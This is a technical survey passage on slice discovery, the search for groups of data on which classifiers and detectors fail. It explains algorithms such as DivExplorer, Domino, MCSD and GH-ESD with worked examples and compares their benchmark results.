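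DivExplorer first marks each example as a mistake, a non-mistake or irrelevant. For the false positive rate of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, a person wrongly predicted to reoffend is a mistake, a person correctly predicted not to reoffend is a non-mistake, and everyone who did reoffend is irrelevant. The mining algorithm counts all three for each combination of attribute values while it searches, so computing the rates takes almost no extra time. The divergence of a combination is its rate minus the rate on the whole dataset. For an error rate, this is the error gap.

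On 6,172 COMPAS records with six attributes, the overall false positive rate was 8.8%. Among rules covering at least 10% of the defendants, the rate diverged most for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, at 30.8%. A complete search can also find conditions that bring the rate back towards normal, which Pastor and colleagues call corrective items. A search that stops at the first bad group cannot find them. For example, the false positive rate for African-American men was 6.2 points above average, but adding the condition "no prior offences" reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

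To show how much each condition contributes, DivExplorer uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the conditions one at a time in every possible order, and credits each condition with the average change in divergence when it enters. Suppose that 2,000 of the pedestrians appear at dusk and the detector misses 200 of them, a divergence of 4 points. Dark clothing alone has a divergence of 5.25 points, and the combination has 24. Then the contributions are:

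- Dark clothing: ½ × [5.25 + (24 − 4)] = 12.6 points
- Dusk: ½ × [4 + (24 − 5.25)] = 11.4 points

They add up to 24, and the nearly equal split makes sense because the detector's miss rate is 5% for everyone who lacks either condition.

Pastor and colleagues also average an attribute value's effect over all the rules it can join, which they call its global divergence. They tested this on 50,000 artificial examples with ten random yes/no attributes, where half the labels were wrong whenever attributes a, b and c were all equal. The error rate is then 50% in the two groups where a, b and c match, but 12.5% both overall and for a = 1 alone. Checking single attributes therefore reveals nothing, but global divergence clearly distinguished a, b and c from the other attributes.

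DivExplorer ranked the two weak groups first and took four seconds. At its default settings, Slice Finder was 4.5 times slower and returned six pairs of conditions from the two groups' definitions, such as a = 1 and b = 1. These pairs have an error rate of 25%, which was high enough for the search to stop there. Slice Finder found the right groups after the experimenters raised the effect size threshold to 1.65, but a tester who didn't already know which groups were weak would have no reason to choose that value.

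An exhaustive search is practical on tables of this size. With a minimum support of 1%, DivExplorer took less than 20 seconds on an ordinary PC for five of six datasets, the largest of which had 50,000 rows. The sixth had 21 attributes and took up to 150 seconds. It had only 1,000 rows, so a group needed just ten rows to reach 1% support, and the number of rules rose steeply. Neither Pastor and colleagues nor *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* remeasured the slices found in real data on a fresh sample.

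### Later methods and current software

*AutoSlicer* (2022) changes the search order by keeping candidate rules in a queue and extending those with the lowest p-values first. It limits rule length, slice size and the number of candidates in each round. Like Slice Finder, it doesn't narrow a rule that is already significant, so it can stop at "dark clothing".

In 2025, researchers ran such searches on automatically generated image attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues use a modified SliceLine to search metadata they generate with CLIP. They describe DebugAgent, which appeared at about the same time, as an extension of HiBug, a tool that uses a GPT-based model to assign the attributes. DebugAgent adds a search for weak slices.

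The original search methods are also available as maintained software. *Sliceline* (De Daran, 2025) documents a Python library that takes a table and a list of model errors and returns the top slices. Apache's machine learning system, SystemDS, includes SliceLine as a built-in function that takes attributes the user has already converted to categories. The *DivExplorer* package on PyPI includes a function for removing redundant rules, and the project lists a 2023 study that applied subgroup analysis to speech models.

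### Limits of the attribute table

If an attribute is missing from the table, the search can only report the closest recorded attribute. Suppose the pedestrian data include the hour but not the clothing. The best available rule is then "dusk", with a miss rate of 10%, which is only four points above average and would not count as a weakness under a ten-point threshold. The tester cannot see from this result that one fifth of the pedestrians at dusk account for 120 of the 200 misses.

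Numeric attributes cause a similar problem, because the searches need categories and someone has to choose the boundaries. For example, a detector might miss 30% of the 400 pedestrians between 29 and 31 metres away, but only 5% of all others. If the table records distance in ten-metre steps with 2,000 pedestrians in each, half of the weak group falls into "20–30 m" and half into "30–40 m". Each range then has 60 misses from the weak group and 90 from everyone else, for a miss rate of 7.5%, which hides most of the weakness.

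Pastor and colleagues prove that when a range is split, at least one part diverges at least as much as the whole, because the divergence of the whole is a weighted average of the divergences of its parts. But the parts are also smaller, which can keep a search from reporting them. With half-metre steps, the weak group becomes four slices of 100 people with 30 misses each. Each slice scores −1.15 in SliceLine at α = 0.95, so none would be reported, and the search cannot join neighbouring ranges. It is therefore worth running a search with several sets of boundaries and using new data to check any slice it finds.

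A single weakness can also fill the list of results with near-duplicate rules. If 380 of the 400 people in dark clothing at dusk are adults and the detector misses 115 of those adults, the rule "dark clothing, dusk and adult" scores 2.58 in SliceLine, just below the 2.60 for "dark clothing and dusk". Slice Finder avoids this repetition by not narrowing rules it has accepted, but it may report rules that are too broad. DivExplorer lists everything and then removes a rule if dropping one of its conditions changes the divergence by no more than a threshold ε. On census data with ε = 0.05, this reduced 4,534 rules to 40.

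But "married and professional" and "husband and professional" were still the top two of those 40. These rules cover largely the same people, but neither is a shortened version of the other, so an analyst would have to compare their members, not their conditions, to find the overlap. An analyst who counts the 40 rules as 40 separate weaknesses will overestimate how many the model has.

Even a short, stable rule may only be correlated with the failure. In the same data, the random forest too often predicted high incomes for married professionals and missed high earners among young, unmarried people who worked 40 hours or less. The model may rely heavily on marital status as a sign of income. If so, the errors come from how the model uses that attribute, and collecting more records of married people might change little. The rules alone are not enough to distinguish this from other explanations,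 such as incomes being harder to predict in some groups.

Shapley contributions do not solve this problem. Suppose someone adds a column for glare to the pedestrian table, and glare is present for exactly the people at dusk. Dusk's contribution to the three-condition rule falls from 11.4 points to 4.5, glare also gets 4.5, and dark clothing rises from 12.6 to 15.1, even though the detector and its mistakes have not changed. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives too little credit to correlated conditions that appear together, and recommend looking at the shorter rules as well. The contributions describe how a difference is distributed over the columns of a particular table, so a tester should not read them as a ranking of causes.

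A rule can be useful even if nobody knows the cause. *Decision Support Through Subgroup Discovery* (2004) distinguishes two uses with a rule that links heart disease to being overweight and over 63. The rule is actionable because a doctor can use it to select patients. It is also operational because a diet can change a patient's weight, which may take the patient out of the group. Losing weight lowers the patient's risk only if weight contributes to the disease, which the rule does not establish. Similarly, developers can use "dark clothing and dusk" to select footage for another test even if glare causes the misses, as long as glare is about as common at dusk in the new footage as in the old.

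## Experiments with planted weaknesses: clustering embeddings

For photographs without recorded attributes, several methods search an embedding for groups on which a model performs poorly. These methods are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses that would show which ones a method missed. Researchers therefore plant a weakness by making a model fail on a group they have chosen, then check whether the method returns that group.

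### How a planted test works

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large benchmark of this kind to test Domino. They started from datasets with many annotations, such as CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 attributes each, and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in a hierarchy of classes. For each test, they chose one annotation for the model to predict and another to define the slice, and then planted the weakness in one of three ways:

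- **Rare subclass:** they removed examples of one subclass until it made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Spurious correlation:** they selected examples so that the label and a second attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice consists of the examples where the two disagree.
- **Noisy labels:** they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of the examples in one subclass.

In an example of the second kind, half of 10,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung and half show a chest drain. If the correlation between the two is 0.6, 4,000 of the 5,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a drain, as do 1,000 of the other 5,000. A model that predicts a collapsed lung from the drain alone is right on 8,000 X-rays and wrong on the 2,000 that show only one of the two.

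Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model on each altered dataset and kept only the settings where the slice met their ten-point threshold for a weakness. Of the 1,235 settings kept, 984 used photographs and the rest used chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. The method under test searches one set of data, and the slicing functions it produces then score the examples in a second set. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-scoring examples that belong to the planted slice.

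This measure is lenient in two ways. If a method returns several slices, the benchmark counts only the best match, but an analyst would not know which slice that is. The ten examples can also all come from one part of the planted slice. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a case where the planted slice was people wearing glasses and Domino returned men wearing glasses, which could lead an analyst to wrongly conclude that the model had a gender bias.

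The measure can also be too strict, because a trained model may have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of them gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with synthetic models, whose predictions are drawn at random with fixed error rates. For photographs, these predictions were correct 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% of the time outside it.

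### The algorithms

Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for one region of high loss at a time. It places a centre in the embedding space and gives each example a weight w that falls with distance from the centre, following a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. It then adjusts the centre and the width in small steps to maximise the weighted average loss:

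Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Spotlight requires the weights to add up to a minimum share of the data, because otherwise the region would shrink around the single worst mistake. Eyuboglu and colleagues set this minimum to 2% in their tests, which for 10,000 pedestrians is a total weight of 200. If a weak group had 100 people, the region would also have to include about 100 neighbours. If the detector misses 30% of the group and 5% of the neighbours, the region's miss rate is 17.5%.

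Domino instead divides the whole dataset into groups. It assumes that each example comes from one of 25 hidden groups, and that each group has its own position and spread in the embedding space, its own mix of correct labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. It fits all of these together by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of example i and j runs over the groups. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It works out how probable each group is for each example, then re-estimates each group from the examples, weighted by those probabilities. At the start, each group consists almost entirely of one kind of outcome, such as missed pedestrians.

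The exponent γ controls how much errors matter compared with appearance. Suppose the model misses 80% of the pedestrians in group A and 5% in group B, and a missed pedestrian's embedding fits B a thousand times better than A. With γ = 1, the miss favours A by only 16 to 1, so the pedestrian goes to B. With γ = 10, which Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the miss favours A by 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, to 1, and the pedestrian goes to A. A high γ produces groups with many errors, but the members of each group are less likely to look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the slices seem incoherent.

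Domino then returns the groups whose predictions differ most from their labels. To describe each group in words, it averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, since otherwise every group of cars would get the description "car". It compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and picks the best match. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

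PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, handles one class at a time and uses the internal representation of the model under test instead of an external embedding such as CLIP. Because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, it first reduces this representation to two dimensions with a program called scvis, which keeps similar images close together. It then adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. The 400 pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk would score 0.30 × 120 = 36, just ahead of the 4,000 partly hidden pedestrians at 0.09 × 360 = 32.4.

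*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier instead of clusters. For each class, the classifier is trained on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the failure direction, and images further along it should be harder for the model. Since CLIP also embeds text, the method can rank phrases along the same direction. One direction per class is easy to inspect, but it can only capture one broad pattern. If a detector fails both on people in very dim light and on people in strong glare, and the embeddings of these two groups lie on opposite sides of those of ordinary images, no linear boundary will separate the failures from the successes.

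All these methods treat two images as similar if some network represents them similarly. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead groups test examples by the training examples that affected them. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if a given training example counted slightly more in training. The method, InfEmbed, compresses these influences into a short list of numbers for each test example and clusters the lists. Two missed pedestrians land in the same cluster if the same training images contributed to both misses. The clusters could point to faulty training data, but InfEmbed requires access to the training set and the model's internals, while Domino needs only the model's predictions.

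MCSD, which Yu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, makes coherence part of the objective. It first links every example to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding, setting qᵢⱼ to 1 if j is one of i's neighbours and to 0 otherwise. It then chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

The first term is the total loss in the slice, the second counts the links between its members, and α is the largest share of the n examples that the slice can contain. The objective multiplies pairs of weights, so this is a quadratic programme, which MCSD solves with a commercial solver. The αn examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the user removes these examples and runs the search again.

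Yu and colleagues define manifold compactness as the average number of links from each member of a slice to other members. With ten neighbours it can't exceed 10, and for a random 5% of the data it would be about 0.5. Every example has exactly ten outgoing links, so maximising the links inside the slice also minimises those that lead out of it.

The second term can bring in examples that the model gets right. With λ = 1, adding a missed pedestrian with a loss of 3 and no neighbours in the slice raises the objective by 3. Adding a correctly detected pedestrian with a loss of 0.1 raises it by 10.1 if she has five links to members of the slice and five from them. This is useful because a slice that contains both the misses and similar people whom the detector found gives a more accurate error rate than a list of misses.

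### Early results

In the original benchmark, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% of the rare-slice settings, 41% of the correlation settings and 39% of the noisy-label settings. The name was among the top ten phrases in roughly half the settings.

To isolate the effect of the mixture model, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave several algorithms the same embeddings. On rare and noisy slices of photographs, Domino's mixture model had a precision at 10 of 63.9%, about twice that of the next best, GEORGE, which clusters each class separately. But on correlation slices, Domino did worse than a baseline that uses no embedding and groups examples by correct label and prediction. This can happen in the X-ray example if the model relies entirely on the drain. The collapsed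 lungs it misses are then exactly the ones without a drain, so the list of misses is already the planted slice. An analyst would still have to notice what those X-rays have in common.

Plumb and colleagues wanted a test in which they knew all of a model's weaknesses, so they built SpotCheck from artificial images. Each image shows simple shapes, and the model's task is to detect whether one of them is a square. Between six and eight features vary across the images, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of the background. Each planted weakness is a group of images that share five to seven features, for example blue striped squares with orange text on a speckled background. During training, every image in the group had the wrong label. The trained models classified almost all images correctly outside the planted groups and almost none correctly inside them, which makes further weak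 groups unlikely.

SpotCheck also measures the discovery rate, the share of planted groups that a method covers, which is stricter than precision at 10. A returned cluster counts towards a planted group only if at least 80% of its images belong to that group, and such clusters must together cover at least 80% of the group. A method still gets credit if it splits "zebras" into "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", since a user could combine them, but not if it finds only ten good examples from a large group.

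Plumb and colleagues ran 100 of these artificial tests and then planted weaknesses in models trained on photographs from the public collections COCO and OpenImages. They also included Barlow, a method that searches an embedding with a decision tree.

| Discovery rate | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 57% |
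| Barlow | 43% | 9% | 39% |

The rates are lower on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the thresholds to 50% precision and 50% coverage on COCO, and to 50% precision and 30% coverage on OpenImages. PlaneSpot came first each time, but the standard errors are about five points, so its lead over Domino and Spotlight on OpenImages could be due to chance.

All four methods did worse when a model had two or three planted groups instead of one, and the Domino benchmark used only one per model. Most also did worse on narrowly defined groups, and all had particular trouble with groups that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

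*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* later reran SpotCheck with a subset of the features and reported that InfEmbed did better than PlaneSpot, which had a discovery rate of 85% in that version.

### MCSD on the public benchmark

The public version of the Domino benchmark, dcbench, contains 886 settings, with correlation slices from CelebA and rare and noisy slices from ImageNet. Yu and colleagues used it to compare MCSD with three older methods. The table gives precision at 10.

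| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD scores about nine to eleven points higher than Domino on every kind of slice. It also scores higher on precision at 25 and on average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account. But more than half of MCSD's top ten images in correlation settings, and about four in ten in the other settings, came from outside the planted slice.

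MCSD also had the highest manifold compactness in all three categories, but this is weak evidence of better slices because MCSD maximises that quantity directly. The precision scores are more informative, since they rely on annotations that MCSD did not use. The comparison leaves out failure directions, InfEmbed and the simple baseline of sorting errors by type, which had beaten Domino on correlation slices. It therefore doesn't show whether MCSD, which scored 47.4% on correlation slices, does better on them than that baseline.

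The 63.9% that Eyuboglu and colleagues reported for rare and noisy slices of photographs is higher than both Domino's and MCSD's scores here. The two studies used different sets of tests and ran the methods separately, so only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

### Why the rankings change

PlaneSpot came first in all three tests by Plumb and colleagues but last on dcbench. One likely reason is that Plumb and colleagues ran PlaneSpot as designed, on the internal representation of the model under test, while Yu and colleagues ran all methods on CLIP embeddings. The planted weaknesses also differ. SpotCheck models fail on nearly every image in the group, so their confidence marks the group clearly, whereas a dcbench model may be only ten points less accurate on its slice. The scoring differs too, since SpotCheck measures how well a method covers a group, while precision at 10 measures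 only whether it puts the right examples at the top. Neither study separates these effects.

Domino and Spotlight ranked in opposite order on SpotCheck and COCO. Plumb and colleagues tested the role of the embedding by replacing CLIP in Domino with the model's own representation. Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 64% to 80%, matching Spotlight's. CLIP learned from web images, which probably resemble COCO's photographs much more than SpotCheck's drawings of striped squares.

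With photographs, the advantage is often reversed. When Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's mixture model on different embeddings, CLIP and the image-only network BiT both gave precision nearly 15 points higher than the trained model's own embedding. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its embedding can separate X-rays with and without a drain, whereas a model that never learned to distinguish a rare subclass may not represent it separately.

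The number of dimensions also affects the results. On a separate set of 50 SpotCheck tests, PlaneSpot found about 85% of the planted groups with two or four dimensions but only 53% with sixteen. Replacing scvis with principal component analysis, a simpler linear projection, reduced the rate in two dimensions to 70%. MCSD seems less sensitive to the embedding. On CelebA, Yu and colleagues tried three networks and found a slice with low accuracy and high compactness each time, though this was a single dataset.

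The number and size of the clusters are harder to choose. Too few clusters merge different weaknesses, and too many split a single weakness. Barlow's decision tree gives some idea of the effect. It found 7% of the planted groups with a depth of 3, which allows at most eight groups, and 48% with a depth of 11. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters automatically, using a criterion that rewards a good fit but penalises each extra cluster. Even so, when it failed to cover a planted group, on average 57% of the group's images were in clusters that mixed several planted groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for ten of the worst cases and could see the groups as separate in eight, so the clustering had joined groups that the embedding kept apart.

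Spotlight's minimum size has a similar effect. Its average discovery rate was 88% with a minimum of 1% or 2% of the data, but 49% with 0.5% and 48% with 4%. The 1% and 2% settings differed in which planted groups they found, depending on how narrowly the groups were defined. A single setting may therefore miss some of a model's weaknesses.

For MCSD, the slice size the user chooses largely determines how serious the weakness appears. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that recognises blond hair with 76.4% accuracy among people who have it. The model's accuracy was 19.2% when they asked for a slice of 1% of the data, 33.8% at 5%, and 67.7% at 30%. The error gap ranged from 57 points to 9, so a gap from MCSD means little without the slice size.

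Plumb and colleagues could tune each method on 20 extra tests with known answers, but a developer looking for unknown weaknesses has no such answers. Yu and colleagues offer a partial solution, a way to choose λ, the weight on compactness, without a planted slice. They split the data in half, run the search on one half and measure the resulting slice on the other. They then choose the λ that gives the most compact slice among those with a large enough error gap (15 points of accuracy for image classifiers). This assumes that compact slices are the ones people can understand.

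### From planted to natural weaknesses

A method that finds planted slices can recover some weaknesses when they exist. How well it works on a real model depends on how closely that model's weaknesses resemble planted ones, and there are reasons to doubt that the resemblance is close.

SpotCheck plants weaknesses by mislabelling every training image in a group, which would rarely happen by accident. Plumb and colleagues tried milder alternatives on 50 tests. When they mislabelled half the images in each group, the models learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 tests, and with 30% mislabelled, in only 5. Leaving the groups out of the training data never worked, because the models recognised squares in the unseen combinations anyway. The results therefore give little evidence about groups that are hard for a model because they are unusual or difficult to see. On COCO, Plumb and colleagues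 also had to discard 25 of the 90 models because they had not learned the planted weaknesses, and the discarded models tended to involve narrower groups.

The researchers also choose planted slices from existing annotations, so each has a name. Many are ordinary categories or attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses, which a network trained on captioned web images probably represents well. A natural weakness might instead depend on the distance to a pedestrian or the angle of the light. The difficulty with position in SpotCheck suggests that embeddings may handle such properties less well.

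The evidence on false alarms is also limited. On SpotCheck, between 2% and 9% of the methods' clusters matched no planted group. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate this figure for COCO, because a cluster that matches no planted group may still be a real weakness. SpotCheck's images are artificial and its models made almost no errors outside the planted groups, so a developer can't use its low rates to predict how many clusters from a real model will be worth investigating.

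When Plumb and colleagues examined maps of models with no planted weaknesses, they found shapes that standard clustering handles badly. One known weakness, frisbees in pictures without dogs or people, appeared as scattered outliers. Another, ties in pictures without people, was split because cats wearing ties formed a separate group. Some weak regions had no clear edge, and the model's confidence declined towards them.

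Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on models with natural weaknesses. For the blond hair classifier, the images they sampled from MCSD's slice all showed men, which fits a well-known weakness of models trained on CelebA. They also tested a detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall and 53.8% in MCSD's slice, and the sampled images were all taken at night. "Pedestrians at night" is a plausible name for this slice, and a developer could act on it. But the 53.8% applies only to the images MCSD selected, so the name still needs to be tested on other pedestrians at night. A few sampled images also don't show that other people would choose the same name, a question that Johnson and colleagues put to study participants.

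Plumb and colleagues ran this kind of check on a model that recognises the tench, a freshwater fish. Earlier work had suggested that the model relied on seeing hands holding the fish, so the weakness would be "tench without people". On the map, however, pictures of tench in nets looked as easy for the model as those with people, and only underwater pictures looked harder. The researchers then collected 40 new images of each kind from the web. The model recognised all 40 fish held by people, 39 of the 40 in nets and 35 of the 40 underwater. These results support the narrower name "tench underwater", although the comparison rests on only six errors.

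## Methods that describe the weak group in words

Plumb and colleagues looked at a map of images first and then came up with the name "tench underwater". Other methods start with words, such as "at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground", then decide which images the words fit and measure the model's errors on those images. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call these two orders "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

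The advantage of starting with words is that the name and the error rate cover the same images, including those the model got right. But the search can only find conditions that a person or a program has proposed.

### Keywords from captions

The method of Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, is called Bias-to-Text and takes its words from the mistakes. A captioning model describes every misclassified image of a class, and a keyword extractor picks out the common terms. Many of these are useless, since the captions of misclassified birds will mostly contain "bird". The method therefore uses CLIP to compare each keyword with both kinds of image:

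score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

Kim and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data have water behind them, so classifiers often fail on waterbirds in a forest. The keyword "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09. Across keywords, the score correlated at −0.95 with a measure of the classifier's accuracy on matching images.

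The score differs from an error rate, so a keyword with a higher score can have a lower error rate. Suppose that similarity were 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the pedestrian example, "dark clothing at dusk" fits 20% of the missed people and 3% of the detected ones, for a score of 0.17. "Partly hidden" fits 60% and 39%, for a score of 0.21, although the detector misses only 9% of that group. Here the score is proportional to the number of misses beyond the average, so it ranks groups exactly as subgroup discovery does with a = 1. A tester who cares about severity should also compute the error rate for each keyword.

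The captioning model affects the results too. Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach" for the best-known biases, but only one produced "rainforest" and "lake". Kim and colleagues warn that such models may not write informative captions for medical or satellite images.

### Attributes from a language model

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) asks ChatGPT for attributes that matter to a task, then uses vision-language models to find them in the images. *HiBug2*, which first appeared as *DebugAgent*, extends this approach. It reports that earlier methods mostly described the main object, so it also asks for attributes of the background and of the whole image, such as sharpness. It gets some of these by showing GPT pairs of images and asking how they differ. GPT then tags every image, and a search checks combinations of tags, dropping any with fewer than ten images.

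Chen and colleagues count a combination of attributes as an error slice if the model's performance on it is at least 0.2 below its overall performance. They tested ResNet18, a standard classifier, on photographs of five kinds of bear and found 1,086 error slices using combinations of three attributes. One slice contained white teddy bears holding nothing, which the model confused with polar bears. They also found 4,808 error slices for a detector of cars and pedestrians.

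The 4,808 weaknesses are too many to investigate one by one, and many must overlap. Some are probably due to chance, because the criteria include no significance test. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, as ResNet18 was on a separate test set, ten randomly chosen images will meet the 0.2 criterion about 5% of the time. A single wrong tag can also change the average performance of a ten-image slice by several points, although Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags don't change a slice's average.

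HiBug2 also predicts weak slices that the test data may not cover. It replaces one tag of a known weak slice with a similar tag, or prompts GPT for combinations that should be difficult. On average, performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall performance, depending on the task and the technique. These averages don't show how many of the predicted slices were weak.

### Amplified correlations, language-model reasoning and logical rules

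FACTS (Yenamandra et al., 2023) keeps the older order but changes the model. It first trains an amplified version that relies even more on easy shortcuts, such as the background behind a bird. Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure using a range of strengths for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The amplified model should fail more consistently on images where the shortcut misleads, making them easier to separate. FACTS then clusters the images using CLIP embeddings. The groups reflect the amplified model's failures, so a tester still has to measure the original model's error rate on them.

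LADDER (Ghosh et al., 2025) gives a language model text related to a classifier's errors and asks it for hypotheses about their causes. It then scores how well each validation image matches each hypothesis, and keeps the hypotheses whose groups of images have a high enough error rate.

A description can also be a logical rule. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera convert each image into a list of its objects and their properties. A rule-learning program then looks for a rule that covers the misclassified images and none of the correctly classified ones. Applied strictly, that requirement would exclude most real weaknesses, because a detector that misses 30% of a group still finds the other 70%. Two of the three programs used can tolerate exceptions or noisy examples. Collevati and colleagues report that the rules correctly described the groups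 they had planted as test weaknesses, such as a rare type of bicycle that resembles a common one.

### GH-ESD: testing for a trend

GH-ESD, which first appeared as *SliceLens* (2025), uses whole sentences as hypotheses and tests them in a different way. Some hypotheses come from a language model that knows only the task. Others come from the data, where a vision-language model describes individual objects and a language model turns recurring features into sentences. The vision-language model then receives an image, the coordinates of an object and a hypothesis, and answers yes or no. The matching score is

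c = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

where z is the number that the model assigns to each answer before choosing one. If these numbers are 2 for yes and 0 for no, the score is 0.88.

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and moves a window along the list, fitting a straight line of error against score in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, or two percentage points of error for every 0.1 of score. False matches by the vision-language model should not produce such a trend. Zhang and colleagues report that the method rejected the hypothesis "very distant cars" because the errors didn't rise consistently.

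However, taking the steepest slope can easily cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues mention five objects as a possible minimum window size. If five objects have evenly spaced scores from 0.85 to 0.95 and the model is wrong only on the highest, the slope is 8, or forty times the threshold. The test can also overlook a real weakness. If a detector misses 30% of all pedestrians who score above 0.5, whatever their exact score, the underlying trend above that score is flat.

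Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope version, and remained stable after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The stricter version seems the safer choice, since it was no less accurate on their benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues built that benchmark, GESD, from the errors that four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, made on more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 21 groups for each task, such as closed umbrellas that the detectors missed. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups. GESD is therefore closer to real use than a benchmark of planted errors. But Zhang and colleagues then replaced all predictions outside the groups with the correct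 answers. This removed the stray errors that could cause false alarms, so the benchmark can't show how many hypotheses would be correct for an unaltered model.

On the detection groups, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2, 31% for HiBug and 28% for FACTS. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it was built for whole images and had to treat an image as an error if any object in it was wrong. Among the top five objects, GH-ESD scored 78% and HiBug2 77% when both used the same language model. Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge of the task. Hypotheses based only on that knowledge reached 62%, compared with 21% for those based only on the data.

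GH-ESD also returned only 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 74% of GH-ESD's hypotheses relevant to a group that the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's combinations. The same model had proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may be biased towards its own wording.

Even a high precision does not guarantee a correct name. These are four of GH-ESD's best matches on the detection and segmentation tasks:

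| Group defined by the experts | GH-ESD's description | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles with riders or people pushing them, seen from the front or back | bicycle partially occluded by a person | 80% |
| People in cars whom the detector misses | out of focus person | 90% |
| Partly hidden airplanes with outlines that are too large | airplanes with custom paint jobs | 90% |
| Apple logos that the model takes for apples | partially occluded apple | 70% |

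The first description is good, but the others miss the condition. A team that acted on the third might collect photographs of painted airplanes, even though the experts attributed the errors to objects blocking the view. Precision at 10 measures only whether the right objects are at the top of the list, not whether the description fits them.

### CB-SLICE: concepts inside the model

CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, describes weak groups in words taken from the model under test. It requires a concept bottleneck model, in which an encoder predicts named concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", from the image, and a label predictor then chooses the class from these concepts alone. A tester can overwrite any concept and see how the predicted class changes.

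CB-SLICE first uses such changes to find the concepts that matter most for the errors. For each misclassified image, it gives concept i the score

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with concept i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with concept i present ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the encoder's probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the list of predicted class probabilities, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

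Suppose the encoder gives a bird a 60% probability of being "medium size". The label predictor receives only yes or no for each concept, so it treats the bird as medium-sized and gives it a 90% probability of being a waterbird. If changing the concept to "absent" lowers this to 30%, the divergence is about 1.03 and the score is 0.4 × 1.03 = 0.41. But if the encoder had given "medium size" a 99% probability, the score would be only 0.01, even if the bird was not medium-sized and correcting the concept would fix the prediction. The formula weights each change by the probability the encoder gives to the new value instead of using the concept's true value, so it can undervalue confident mistakes.

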